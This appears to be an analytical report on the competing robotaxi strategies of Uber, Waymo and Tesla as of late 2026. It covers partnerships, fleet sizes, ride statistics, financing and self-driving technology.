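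### How Uber earns money from a robotaxi

On an ordinary trip, Uber keeps part of the fare and the driver gets the rest. The driver pays for the car and fuel, and usually earns nothing while waiting. Uber (2026) reported in its August prepared remarks that its ride business had reached an operating margin of 7.6%. If that is a share of what riders pay, as Uber's company-wide margin is, Uber makes about $1.50 on a $20 ride. Uber can operate on such a small margin partly because it owns so few of the cars.

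When Uber passes a trip to a robotaxi company that owns its fleet, that company takes the driver's place, and Uber keeps a share of the fare or a fee. Uber earns less when there are fewer trips, but it doesn't lose money on a parked car.

Alternatively, Uber can buy the cars itself and pay a developer for the driving software. It then keeps the fare but must also pay for the car, the depot and the insurance, however few trips the car makes. In an invented example, each trip brings in $15 and costs $5 for charging, cleaning and software, and the car costs another $150 a day whether or not it moves. If Uber takes 20% of the fares on someone else's car, it receives $90 from 30 trips a day and $30 from 10. If it owns the car, it makes $150 on 30 trips a day, breaks even on 15 and loses $50 on 10.

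A fleet company or an investment fund can also buy the cars and rely on Uber for trips. This keeps the purchase off Uber's accounts, but the buyer takes on the risk that the cars sit empty and will want a good return for taking it. If buyers doubt that the cars will be busy, Uber may have to guarantee them a minimum income, which would shift much of the risk back to Uber.

### The partners

Uber signed up new partners quickly in March 2026. Within about two weeks it announced a deal with Zoox and another with Nissan and Wayve, and put Motional's cars on its app with safety operators, as Insurance Journal's *Uber And Motional Launch Commercial Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026) reported. The Nvidia plan followed on 16 March, and an agreement with the electric carmaker Rivian followed on 19 March.

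Rivian will supply both the car and the driving software, so it will compete directly with Nvidia's full stack. Uber plans to invest up to $1.25 billion in the company, starting with $300 million if regulators approve, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (2026). Uber or its fleet partners will buy 10,000 robotaxis based on Rivian's R2 and offer them only on Uber's app. The number could eventually rise to 50,000.

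The table lists the main partners as of early December 2026.

| Partner | Where | Car | Stage | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Austin and Atlanta | Waymo's own fleet | Driverless service | Only on Uber's app until January 2028 |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Driverless service | With operators from March 2026; driverless since 2 December |
| Zoox | Las Vegas | Zoox's own pod-shaped car | Driverless service | On Uber's app since 16 November 2026 |
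| Nuro and Lucid | Bay Area, then Houston | Lucid Gravity | Driverless tests in the Bay Area | Both launches planned for 2027 |
| Nvidia | Los Angeles and the Bay Area | Not announced | No service yet | First half of 2027 |
| Rivian | San Francisco and Miami | Rivian R2 | No service yet | 2028 |
| WeRide | Abu Dhabi and Riyadh | WeRide's own fleet | Driverless in Abu Dhabi | Both cities on Uber's app by November 2025 |
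| Wayve | London, with Tokyo planned | Carmakers' models with Wayve's software | Licensed driver in every London car | Tokyo planned for 2026 |

In August Khosrowshahi also expected to launch by the end of the year with two Chinese companies, Baidu in London and Pony in Zagreb. Baidu had not started by 2 December, when the supervised Wayve trial was still London's only such service.

Nvidia will face competition within Uber's own app. In the Bay Area, Uber expects to offer Nuro's software in early 2027, Nvidia's by the middle of the year and Rivian's in 2028. That suits Uber, which could compare them on the same streets and send more trips to the best. But the competition gives Nvidia less reason to treat Uber as a special customer. Khosrowshahi was also slightly less specific about Nvidia's timing in August than in March, saying that Uber expected to be in Los Angeles and San Francisco "in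 2027" without mentioning the first half. He may just have been brief, since he was listing many launches at once.

Motional is an example of why Uber might want to keep a struggling partner. It signed a ten-year agreement with Uber in 2022 and tested in Las Vegas with safety monitors from that year, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). It then missed a launch deadline with Lyft. In 2024 one of its two founding owners, Aptiv, stopped funding it, and it cut about 40% of its staff. Hyundai put in another $1 billion, and Motional replaced its old driving system with one built around a single AI model. Uber could wait because it had other partners and human drivers. But Motional's Las Vegas fleet is starting small, so the recovery has not yet given Uber many cars.

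Some of these partnerships cost Uber much more than a share of each fare. It has invested $500 million in Lucid, including $200 million in April 2026, and the planned fleet of Lucid cars with Nuro's software has grown from at least 20,000 to at least 35,000. Uber is paying for capacity and, in Rivian's case, exclusivity. Waymo, which has the most robotaxis on American roads, doesn't need Uber's money and wants less exclusivity.

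### Waymo's move to its own app

Waymo and Uber ended their Phoenix pilot in 2026, after three years of offering Waymo's cars on Uber's app, as *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reported in June. In July, Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice that it would offer rides in Austin and Atlanta through its own app from January 2028 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). Uber's shares fell by more than 4% that day.

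Only the exclusivity ends in January 2028, though Maxwell and some other reporters treat that date as the end of the partnership. Waymo said it would keep offering rides through Uber until their current agreement ends in May 2028, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Nuying Huang (2026), in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*, also expects the contract to expire in May.

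In November 2026, riders in the two cities could still book a Waymo only through Uber's app, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). For about four months in 2028, they should be able to use either app. The companies could still sign a new agreement after that, but Waymo has a clear reason to want its own customers. "It's important for us to have that relationship with the rider," Mawakana said.

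The partners had also been arguing about the service. IT之家 reports that Waymo questioned how Uber routed and cleaned its cars, while Uber felt restricted in how it could deploy them. In May a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta, reportedly because Uber had planned their routes poorly. Uber wrote to Waymo about cars that had illegally passed school buses. Much of this comes from anonymous insiders, so it isn't clear who was right about Atlanta. But such arguments are predictable when two companies divide one service, and Nvidia, Uber and a carmaker would be dividing theirs three ways.

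Uber and Waymo also have different political interests. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of trips on robotaxi platforms during a three-year pilot. Uber could easily meet that requirement, but Waymo's own app could not because it has no human drivers. Waymo supported high licence fees for new robotaxi operators, which it could afford more easily than the smaller companies that Uber hopes will replace it.

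When exclusivity ends, Uber will be free to offer other robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta. Whether that makes up for losing Waymo depends on how good those robotaxis are by 2028.

The larger danger for Uber is that its other partners will do the same once they succeed. Mawakana said of Waymo's early days that "we would partner because we didn't have the scale". A company with 50 cars in a city can't offer short waits through its own app, so it benefits greatly from Uber's riders and human drivers, but with 1,000 cars it may no longer need them. Zoox already has its own service in Las Vegas and uses Uber as a second source of riders.

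Uber's best defence is a long contract or ownership of the cars. Motional's agreement should last until about 2032, and Rivian's 10,000 cars can appear only on Uber's app. Nvidia is less likely than Waymo to compete with Uber for riders because it has no app, though it does sell to Uber's competitors.

Waymo's expansion has not stopped Uber from growing so far. The value of Uber's ride bookings rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company wrote that growth in American trips had accelerated. It had also cut prices, especially in markets including Los Angeles and San Francisco, where Waymo already operates. Uber attributed the cuts to insurance savings, though competition may also have played a part. In either case, Uber has time to develop its other partnerships.

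### Promised vehicles and actual cars

Uber's city target has risen faster than its number of cars. In November 2025, according to TipRanks, it expected to have robotaxis in at least ten cities by the end of 2026. By February 2026 its target was 15. In August 2026 Khosrowshahi said Uber offered robotaxis in seven cities and was on track for all 15.

The launches Khosrowshahi named would not have been enough to reach 15 cities by the end of December. Las Vegas was already on the app, so his list added only the Bay Area, London, Tokyo and Zagreb, for a total of 11. Nuro and Lucid have since set their public Bay Area launch for early 2027, so Uber would need at least five launches he did not name to reach 15. The count also includes cities where a human still sits behind the wheel, and it doesn't reflect how many cars operate in each city.

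Uber announced a $10 billion pledge with its August results, including a plan to obtain 120,000 vehicles over several years. Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, a broker's summary of the call, describes Uber's commitments to carmakers as "take-or-pay", which means the buyer has to pay for the agreed quantity even if it doesn't take delivery. This makes the pledge more serious than a statement of ambition, but Uber could end up paying for cars whose driving software isn't ready.

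Ten billion dollars would be a tight budget if Uber bought all 120,000 cars itself. It comes to about $83,000 per car, and Uber must also pay for depots and fleet operations. Uber is presumably counting on outside investors to buy many of the cars.

Uber's known agreements account for only part of the total. The minimums are 35,000 cars from Lucid, 10,000 from Rivian and 5,000 from Stellantis, or 50,000 altogether. Taking the maximum of 50,000 from Rivian would raise that to 90,000. The other 30,000 would have to come from larger orders or other carmakers.

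Uber forecast about 700 fully autonomous vehicles for the end of 2026 and 2,000 for 2027, which are about 0.6% and 1.7% of the longer-term target of 120,000. These figures don't rule out the target, because most of the cars are not due until 2027 or later. Rivian's first robotaxis are due in 2028. But Uber, whose experience so far is with hundreds of cars, would have to add tens of thousands a year soon afterwards.

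The number of Waymo cars among the 700 is important, but Uber did not give it with the forecast. If "fully autonomous" means driverless, the total excludes Wayve's supervised cars in London. Motional's driverless fleet is new and small, Zoox joined the app only in November, and Nuro isn't carrying the public yet, so Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta probably make up a large part of the American total. But cars in Abu Dhabi and elsewhere abroad could make up much of the 700, so Waymo's may not be the majority.

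If Waymo supplies several hundred of Uber's robotaxis, Uber could reach 2,000 in 2027 and then lose a substantial part of its fleet in May 2028. A breakdown by partner would show how well its other partners are doing. Waymo already has roughly 4,000 cars in the United States, including those it provides through Uber. That is almost six times Uber's year-end forecast for all its partners combined.

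### Morningstar's objection and Uber's reply

Waymo's departure would also make Uber's growth more expensive. Morningstar's Martin Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, argues that Uber is best off when a partner owns the robotaxis. Waymo is one of the largest companies that can do this, but it has increasingly entered new American cities alone. Szumski thinks this raises the odds that Uber will have to finance cars itself and keep them on its balance sheet.

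Szumski is also concerned about Uber's driver shortages outside the United States, which are partly due to high fuel prices. If the shortages continue, Uber may have to add robotaxis before they make financial sense. This is a serious problem for the hybrid model, in which human drivers are supposed to let Uber wait.

In Uber's results on the same day, its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said the company was keeping a rigorous approach to its capital and setting demanding criteria for investments in self-driving as well as in its main businesses, according to ABC Bourse. But he did not set a limit on how many cars Uber would own or a minimum return that a fleet must earn. The take-or-pay contracts also reduce Uber's freedom to stop if the first fleets do badly.

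Uber can probably afford the pledge. Its free cash flow, the money left after running and investing in the business, exceeded $10 billion in the year to June 2026. The pledge equals roughly one year of that cash flow and is spread over several years, though Uber has also agreed to buy the delivery company Delivery Hero. Szumski's objection is mainly about the quality of the business. A company that owns tens of thousands of cars has to keep paying for them in a recession, while an app that only takes a share of fares would earn less.

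Uber hopes to limit this by bringing in outside money. Longport reports that every dollar Uber has invested in its partners has attracted $2.50 from other investors, and that Uber is working on separate funds to finance the vehicles. The $2.50 figure is encouraging, but investing in a partner is different from financing vehicles. Someone who buys shares in a self-driving developer can profit if its technology proves valuable, while the owner of a robotaxi needs the car to earn back its price before it wears out.

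## Waymo's case: its own driver and its own app

Waymo's strategy is nearly the opposite of Uber's. It develops its own driving software, fits the equipment to its cars, and in most cities takes bookings only through its own app. It must pay for most of this long before fares cover the cost. In return, it already has a large fleet and regular customers in both places where the Uber–Nvidia cars are due to start.

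### The service in San Francisco and Los Angeles

Waymo doesn't publish regular fleet figures. The most detailed breakdown is Bloomberg's, which *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced on 1 September with Waymo as the source.

| Area | Cars | Square miles served | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 | Waymo's app |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 | Waymo's app |
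| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 | Waymo's app |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 | Uber |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 | Uber |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 | Waymo's app |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 | Waymo's app |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | Waymo's app |
| Orlando | Over 50 | 60 | Waymo's app |
| Houston | Over 50 | 50 | Waymo's app |
| San Antonio | Dozens | Over 60 | Waymo's app |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 | Waymo's app |
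| San Diego | Dozens | 50 | Waymo's app |
| Tampa | Dozens | 50 | Waymo's app |

Herger puts the total at 3,800 or more. That is slightly high as a minimum, since the listed minimums add up to 3,600 plus dozens of cars in each of four cities, but the real number is probably higher. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June, all with its older equipment, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. A November recall covered 4,488, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Recalls can include cars that aren't carrying passengers yet, so neither number counts only working robotaxis.

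In Los Angeles, Waymo had about seven cars per square mile it served. Uber and Nvidia would need about 900 cars to match that over the same area, more than Uber expects to have from all its partners worldwide at the end of 2026. They won't need to match it at first, because Uber can send a human driver when no robotaxi is close.

The Los Angeles service area was still only about a quarter the size of the city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that critics often raise this point, which applies to most of Waymo's cities. But in late October Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles across five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Los Angeles riders can now go down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance.

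Waymo has served San José's airport since November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. It began serving San Francisco International in January 2026, at first only for some riders and from the rental car centre, not the terminals. It currently can't use freeways to reach either airport. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere in November 2026, after the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). San José's airport is more than 40 miles from central San Francisco, so few people will want to make that trip on ordinary streets.

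### Slower growth in California

The best ride figures come from California, where operators must report to the CPUC every quarter. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026. That was its busiest month there, up 50% from September 2025. But rides for the third quarter totaled 4.08 million, 3% fewer than in the second.

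Rides fell in the quarter because July and August were weak, at about 288,000 a week. They rose to about 357,000 a week in September. Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in May, because of an earlier set of problems, and gradually brought them back from the end of July. That timing is consistent with the drop and recovery. The average ride with a passenger also lengthened, from 3.93 miles to 4.25, though Hubbard thinks airport trips and a larger service area may have contributed.

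The 50% figure overstates current growth. Waymo was already providing 330,400 rides a week in April, before the freeway pause, and September was only 8% above that. At that pace, rides would grow by about 20% a year. This estimate is rough because it rests on one good month after a disruption, but Waymo was tripling its rides a year or two ago, and growth in its largest market has clearly slowed.

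It's harder to say why. A shortage of cars probably isn't the reason, since Waymo kept adding them and they drove more miles with nobody aboard. Waymo may be running out of new customers in the neighbourhoods it has served longest. It got permission to carry paying riders across a much larger part of California only in mid-August, so it had little chance to find new customers elsewhere. The area it reports on has since grown from five counties to 18, but Hubbard warns that this reflects Waymo's intentions, because the public data don't show where the rides took place.

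If robotaxi supply is catching up with demand in the older neighbourhoods, Uber and Nvidia will find fewer people in 2027 who want a robotaxi and can't get one. Most of their passengers would have to come from Waymo or from Uber's human drivers. Uber can easily move its riders into robotaxis, but this adds no trips to its app unless the robotaxi is cheaper or better.

### How many rides Waymo provides nationwide

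Herger also estimated that Waymo provides around 4 million rides a month across the country. Herger multiplied the Bay Area's 1.4 million by about three, because the Bay Area has just under a third of the cars.

The 1.4 million almost certainly covers all of California. April's rate of 330,400 rides a week, which includes Los Angeles, comes to about 1.4 million a month. Waymo has combined the two regions before, telling CBS News in November 2025 that it provided more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. If 1,200 cars had made 1.4 million trips in the Bay Area alone, each would have averaged 39 a day, leaving almost no rides for the 900 cars in Los Angeles.

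The Bay Area and Los Angeles together have about 2,100 of the 3,800 cars, or 55%. If cars in other states are as busy as those in California, the September total works out as follows:

1,528,823 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 2.8 million rides a month, or about 645,000 a week

The California cars averaged about 24 rides a day on these numbers, close to the range Khosrowshahi gave for robotaxis on Uber's app. Cars in the newest cities probably average fewer, because the service areas are small and Waymo is still letting riders in gradually. If every car outside California gave half as many rides as the California cars, the national total would be about 2.1 million a month. The fleet figures are also loose minimums from September 1, and Waymo may have added cars during the month.

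| Basis | Rides a month | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| Treating California's total as the Bay Area's | 4 million | 930,000 |
| Other cars as busy as California's | 2.8 million | 645,000 |
| Other cars half as busy | 2.1 million | 500,000 |
| Waymo's statement, November 2026 | Over 2.1 million | Over 500,000 |
| Waymo's target for the end of 2026 | 4.3 million | 1 million |

The latest figure from Waymo itself, in Popa's report on the freeway ban, is more than half a million trips a week, which fits either version of the corrected estimate. But the figure is old. FutureSearch found that Waymo first announced 500,000 in late March and that Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July or October earnings calls. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Alphabet's chief executive spoke about Waymo's new vehicle but not its rides. Waymo would normally want to announce that it had passed 600,000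 or 750,000, although the freeway trouble may have made it cautious.

The correction matters because the mistaken estimate would put Waymo almost at its target. Waymo (2025) said in December 2025 that it was "on a path" to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (Levin) reports that a co-chief executive later repeated the goal to Bloomberg. Even if all 4,488 cars in the November recall were in service, each would have to make about 32 trips a day to reach the goal, a third more than the California cars managed in their best month. Without freeways, Waymo will almost certainly miss the target. FutureSearch's central forecast for the next figure Alphabet reports, early in 2027, is 650,000 rides a week.

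### How Waymo's cars drive

Waymo calls its combination of sensors, computers and software the Waymo Driver. Most of its fleet still uses the fifth generation, introduced in 2020 and fitted to the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV. It has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The sixth generation, as Waymo presented it in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo reduced the number of sensors mainly to save money. The new version also has microphones that can pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

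The clearest difference between Waymo's car and Nvidia's Hyperion is that Waymo's has four lidars and Hyperion has one. Waymo's car can measure distances by laser on every side, while a Hyperion car must rely more on radar and cameras where its single lidar can't see. Tesla goes further and uses cameras for driving, without lidar. Fewer sensors make a car cheaper, but its software must infer more. If a cyclist in dark clothes approaches from the side at night, a camera may show very little, but a lidar can still measure the distance because it supplies its own light.

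Waymo also makes a detailed three-dimensional map of the streets before it starts service in a city, including kerbs, lanes, crossings, signs and traffic lights. The car can locate itself to within centimetres by matching its sensor data to this map, and it can use the map to identify the traffic light for its lane before the light is visible. The software then mainly has to deal with things that move or have changed.

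The drawback is that someone has to make the map and keep it up to date. Roadworks can move the lanes overnight, and the car must then rely on its sensors instead of the map. The published Alpamayo models plan a path from video without such a map. That could help Nvidia enter new cities sooner, though its complete driving system may still use one. The companies' plan to collect data in each launch city suggests they also expect plenty of local work.

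Waymo's newer driving models are more like Nvidia's than the two companies' histories would suggest. In December 2025 Waymo described a large "foundation model" with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data and handles quick reactions. The slow part is a vision-language model, trained with help from Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's example was a burning vehicle ahead, where a sensible driver would turn round even if a lane were clear. Another network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path, which a separate program in the car then checks.

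Waymo also distils its large models into smaller ones for the car, as Nvidia does with Alpamayo. It trains other models to simulate traffic and to pick out bad driving. In February 2026 it presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a model its sister company Google DeepMind built to generate virtual worlds. The simulator produces camera and lidar data for situations Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado.

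So a reasoning model alone is unlikely to give Nvidia much of an advantage over Waymo. Outsiders can test Nvidia's open models but not Waymo's. However, Waymo's system has been carrying passengers with no one at the wheel for years.

### The argument for keeping everything in one company

The best argument for Waymo's approach is its experience on the road. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by early 2026 its cars had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). When one of those cars makes a mistake, Waymo has the recording, the software, the map and the depot, so it doesn't need to ask a partner for any of them.

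The miles are weaker evidence about the newest cars. newmobility.news describes the sixth generation as validated over those 200 million miles, but older Jaguars must have driven nearly all of them, because the sixth generation had only just begun running without safety drivers. Waymo can reuse what it learned about how people behave at a junction, but it still has to show that new sensors, on a vehicle of a different shape, work as well as the old ones.

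Waymo's second advantage is direct contact with riders, which it has started to use. In June Waymo (2026) introduced Premier, an invitation-only membership that costs $29.99 a month, first in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Members get priority when they request a car, up to five free cancellations a month, and 10% of each fare back as credit. A member who spends $300 a month on fares recovers the fee in credit and then has a reason to open Waymo's app before Uber's. Uber and Nvidia would most like to have these customers, and Waymo began signing them up a year before the two companies' planned launch.

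Waymo also pays no commission on its own app. Waymo and Uber haven't published how they divide fares in Austin and Atlanta, and part of Uber's share pays for depot work that Waymo would otherwise have to buy. If, for example, an app took 20% of a $20 fare, Waymo would give up about $1.4 million a week on California's 357,000 weekly rides, or $74 million a year. That is far less than Waymo spends on expansion. Waymo probably gains more from being able to set prices, choose which rider gets the next car and sell memberships than from avoiding the commission.

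Uber's objection, that a fleet without human drivers must leave cars idle between peaks, still applies. Waymo can partly address it by using the cars for other services. When its Phoenix pilot with Uber ended, Waymo moved the cars to DoorDash deliveries and a public transport service with Via, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026). This could fill some quiet hours, although people tend to order dinner at about the same time as demand for rides is high.

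### New cities and the money behind them

Waymo and Uber have announced no further cities together since Austin and Atlanta opened in 2025, Insurance Journal reported in June. Waymo has still grown quickly, from six metropolitan areas in early February 2026. It reached 14 on 1 September, when it opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Riders use Waymo's own app in 12 of the 14.

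Waymo wrote that tens of thousands of people in each of the three new cities had already signed up. Signing up is free, and many of them may ride only once, out of curiosity. But with only dozens of cars in each city, Waymo didn't need Uber to find passengers. This weakens Uber's claim that a new fleet needs its app to stay busy, at least for a company as well known as Waymo. Motional or Nvidia would be unlikely to get the same response.

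Waymo's money comes mostly from Alphabet. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Outside investors Sequoia Capital, DST Global and Dragoneer led the round, but Bloomberg had reported earlier that Alphabet would put in $13 billion. Waymo confirmed that Alphabet took part but did not disclose the amount. If the earlier report is right, outsiders supplied about $3 billion, so the valuation depends less on their judgement than the $16 billion total suggests.

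Even so, Waymo raised more in one round than the $10 billion Uber has pledged over several years for vehicles from all its partners. Having a rich parent also lets Waymo own cars that may take years to pay for themselves, a burden that worries Uber's investors. The risk is that Waymo depends on Alphabet's continued support, and Alphabet could decide to spend the money on its AI data centres instead, where it is already investing heavily.

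### The slow opening of cities

Waymo follows a long routine in each new city. In Germany, where it announced launch plans in August, it intended to begin by mapping the streets and running test drives with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The next step is driverless rides for employees, as Waymo's *From the road* (2026) described in July for four American cities. Waymo then invites members of the public in batches, and later lets anyone book.

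In February Waymo (2026) wrote of "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities during the year, including Tokyo and London. Eight had opened by September, though that wording did not commit Waymo to opening them. Together the eight had perhaps 500 cars, about an eighth of the fleet. For now, Waymo is adding cities much faster than it is adding rides outside its older markets.

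Regulators caused part of the delay. The California DMV approved Waymo's larger operating area on 21 November 2025, as Waymo noted when it asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve it too. The CPUC's letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), is dated 14 August 2026, almost nine months later. Waymo had hoped to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026 but opened there in September. If the most experienced operator in the state had to wait that long for approval to extend an existing service, Uber and Nvidia can't assume that regulators will approve a new one in a few weeks.

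Waymo responds to criticism that it is slow by saying that a driverless service requires this preparation, and that it can now prepare many cities at once. It opened three cities on the same day, which is good support for the second claim. The first claim is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much preparation is enough. Nvidia's software could go through the same steps much faster if it needs no detailed map and copes well with unfamiliar streets, though nobody has yet seen it do so with passengers.

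### Cars from other companies

Waymo's larger weakness is that it doesn't build cars. The February 2026 article *Waymo's next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers* explains that Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace at the end of 2024. Waymo therefore can't order more of the vehicle that makes up most of its fleet, and it needs cars both to replace old ones and to grow.

The first replacement is the Ojai, a flat-floored electric minivan that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for robotaxi service. All riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix could get one from August, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026). But *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (AutoTechInsight, 2026) reported that Waymo had only about 300 in commercial service that month. American tariffs and security rules on Chinese cars also make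 it risky for Waymo to rely on Zeekr for tens of thousands more.

Hyundai is therefore the more important supplier. It reportedly plans to provide 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028 from its factory in Georgia, more than ten times Waymo's present fleet. AutoTechInsight valued the deal at up to $2.5 billion, or $50,000 a car, which probably doesn't include Waymo's sensors and computers. In July Waymo was still testing the Ioniq 5 with a specialist aboard, and FutureSearch expected the first to join the fleet in December.

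Waymo responds that it builds a driver, not a vehicle. It designed its sixth-generation driver to fit several models and has discussed future ones with Toyota. If one carmaker drops out, as Jaguar did, Waymo can move its equipment to another's cars. It installs the equipment at its own factory near Phoenix, and Electrek reports that it is working towards a capacity of tens of thousands of cars a year there. Nvidia makes a similar argument for Hyperion, but expects the carmaker to install the equipment.

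The answer is convincing over several years but less so over one or two. A new vehicle needs testing and permits even when the software is largely the same, and in the meantime Waymo has to take what its suppliers can deliver. Hyundai also controls Motional, whose driverless Ioniq 5s compete for riders on Uber's app in Las Vegas. Hyundai has good commercial reasons to sell to both companies, but Waymo will be buying most of its next fleet from a competitor's owner.

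## Tesla's case: cheap cars built in large numbers

Tesla builds its own cars, fits them with cameras instead of lidar, and trains its driving software on recordings from its customers' cars. Chief executive Elon Musk argues that Tesla can therefore add robotaxis faster and more cheaply than a company that has to order vehicles from a carmaker.

Tesla (2026) built 451,758 cars in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about 1.8 million a year, or almost 5,000 a day. Waymo's recall in November covered 4,488 cars, so Tesla would have a larger fleet than Waymo if it could use one day's production as robotaxis.

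### Millions of cars and a software update

Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* records Musk saying in October 2025 that Tesla had millions of cars on the road that "with a software update, become full self-driving cars". If he is right, most of the fleet already exists and Tesla's customers have paid for it, whereas Uber has pledged $10 billion to obtain vehicles.

Tesla owners must still watch the road constantly, because the software Tesla sells them, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, is a Level 2 system. In October 2026 Tesla said it expected to offer them a driverless version by the middle of 2027. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, noted that the usual estimate over the past decade had been the end of the following year. Musk conceded in January 2025 that cars with Tesla's previous computer would need a new one, so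 a software update alone won't be enough for many of the older cars.

The argument is much stronger for new cars. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* lists annual capacity of more than 950,000 cars in Shanghai, 550,000 in California, 375,000 in Berlin and 375,000 in Texas. The total is at least 2.25 million, and Tesla was using about 80% of it in the second quarter. At that rate, Tesla would take about ten days to build the 50,000 cars that Hyundai reportedly plans to build for Waymo by 2028.

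Analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC think Tesla lowers its cost per car by owning its factories and using only cameras, according to 刘 (2026) in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*. In the same article, Wang Haojun, finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony, objects that charging, insurance, maintenance, parking and staff also make up a large share of the cost, so a company that cuts only the price of the car gains little. Wang works for a competitor, but the point is hard to dispute. Tesla can build 5,000 cars in a day, but building the depots to clean and charge them would take far longer.

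### Cameras and one learned system

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its cars now estimate distance using video from cameras that face in every direction.

Tesla's driving software is "end to end", which means one large neural network takes in the video and produces the driving commands. It learns to do all the jobs that classical driving software divides among separate programs. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the inputs include up to 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, the car's own motion, sound, and an ordinary navigation map with the route. He put the total at about two billion tokens, which the network reduces to two, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

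The network learns mainly from camera recordings paired with what a good driver did next. One of Elluswamy's examples was a large puddle, which the car can drive through or avoid by briefly entering the oncoming lane. An engineer would struggle to write a rule for this, because the right choice depends on how deep the puddle looks and how far ahead the road is clear. Human drivers make such choices all the time, and a network can learn from recordings of them.

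By December 2026, 1.7 million customers were paying for Tesla's driver assistance, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla can learn from their driving by having their cars look for particular events, such as a driver suddenly taking over, and send back the video. Nvidia would like to learn from many carmakers' fleets in the same way, but it needs the carmakers' agreement first.

Nvidia's own experiments suggested that more data from ordinary driving adds little after a certain point. Tesla's advantage is therefore in rare events, which its 1.7 million customers will encounter often. However, their cars provide little data on how an empty robotaxi could get unstuck. When a customer's car gets stuck, the customer drives it away, so the recording only shows how a person solved the problem.

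The cause of a mistake is also harder to find in a single network than in separate programs that pass data to one another. Tesla partly addresses this by training the network to produce other outputs that people can inspect. In version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began sending to North American customers on 21 November, the driving model itself draws a live picture of the surroundings and the car's intended path. This should help passengers and engineers, but the picture could be right while the steering is wrong, just as Alpamayo's written explanations sometimes failed to match its paths.

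Tesla also said version 15 handled important safety situations 25 times better than the previous version. The improvement may be real and large, but the number means little without a definition of those situations and a count of the failures.

### Why Tesla expects to need less local preparation

A Tesla has no detailed map like Waymo's, so it has to identify the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights from video every time it drives down a street. This makes the software's task harder, but Tesla can skip the mapping when it enters a new city. Tesla's customers have probably driven most of the city's streets already, so the network has learned from local roads before the first robotaxi arrives.

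The best support for this comes from Austin. Tesla began driverless rides there in January 2026 and by early June had extended them to the whole metropolitan area with only about 20 driverless cars, as 刘 reported. A company that had to map every street would have little reason to cover such a large area for 20 cars. Riders benefited less than the size of the area suggests, because a car could easily be half an hour away.

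Tesla's record in other cities is weaker. It started in Austin in June 2025 with safety operators, and didn't open in Dallas or Houston until April 2026. Despite its extensive mapping, Waymo opened eight new metropolitan areas between February and September. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla said in July it had logged driverless miles in six cities in two states. That was quick growth from three cities in April, but most of the six had very few cars.

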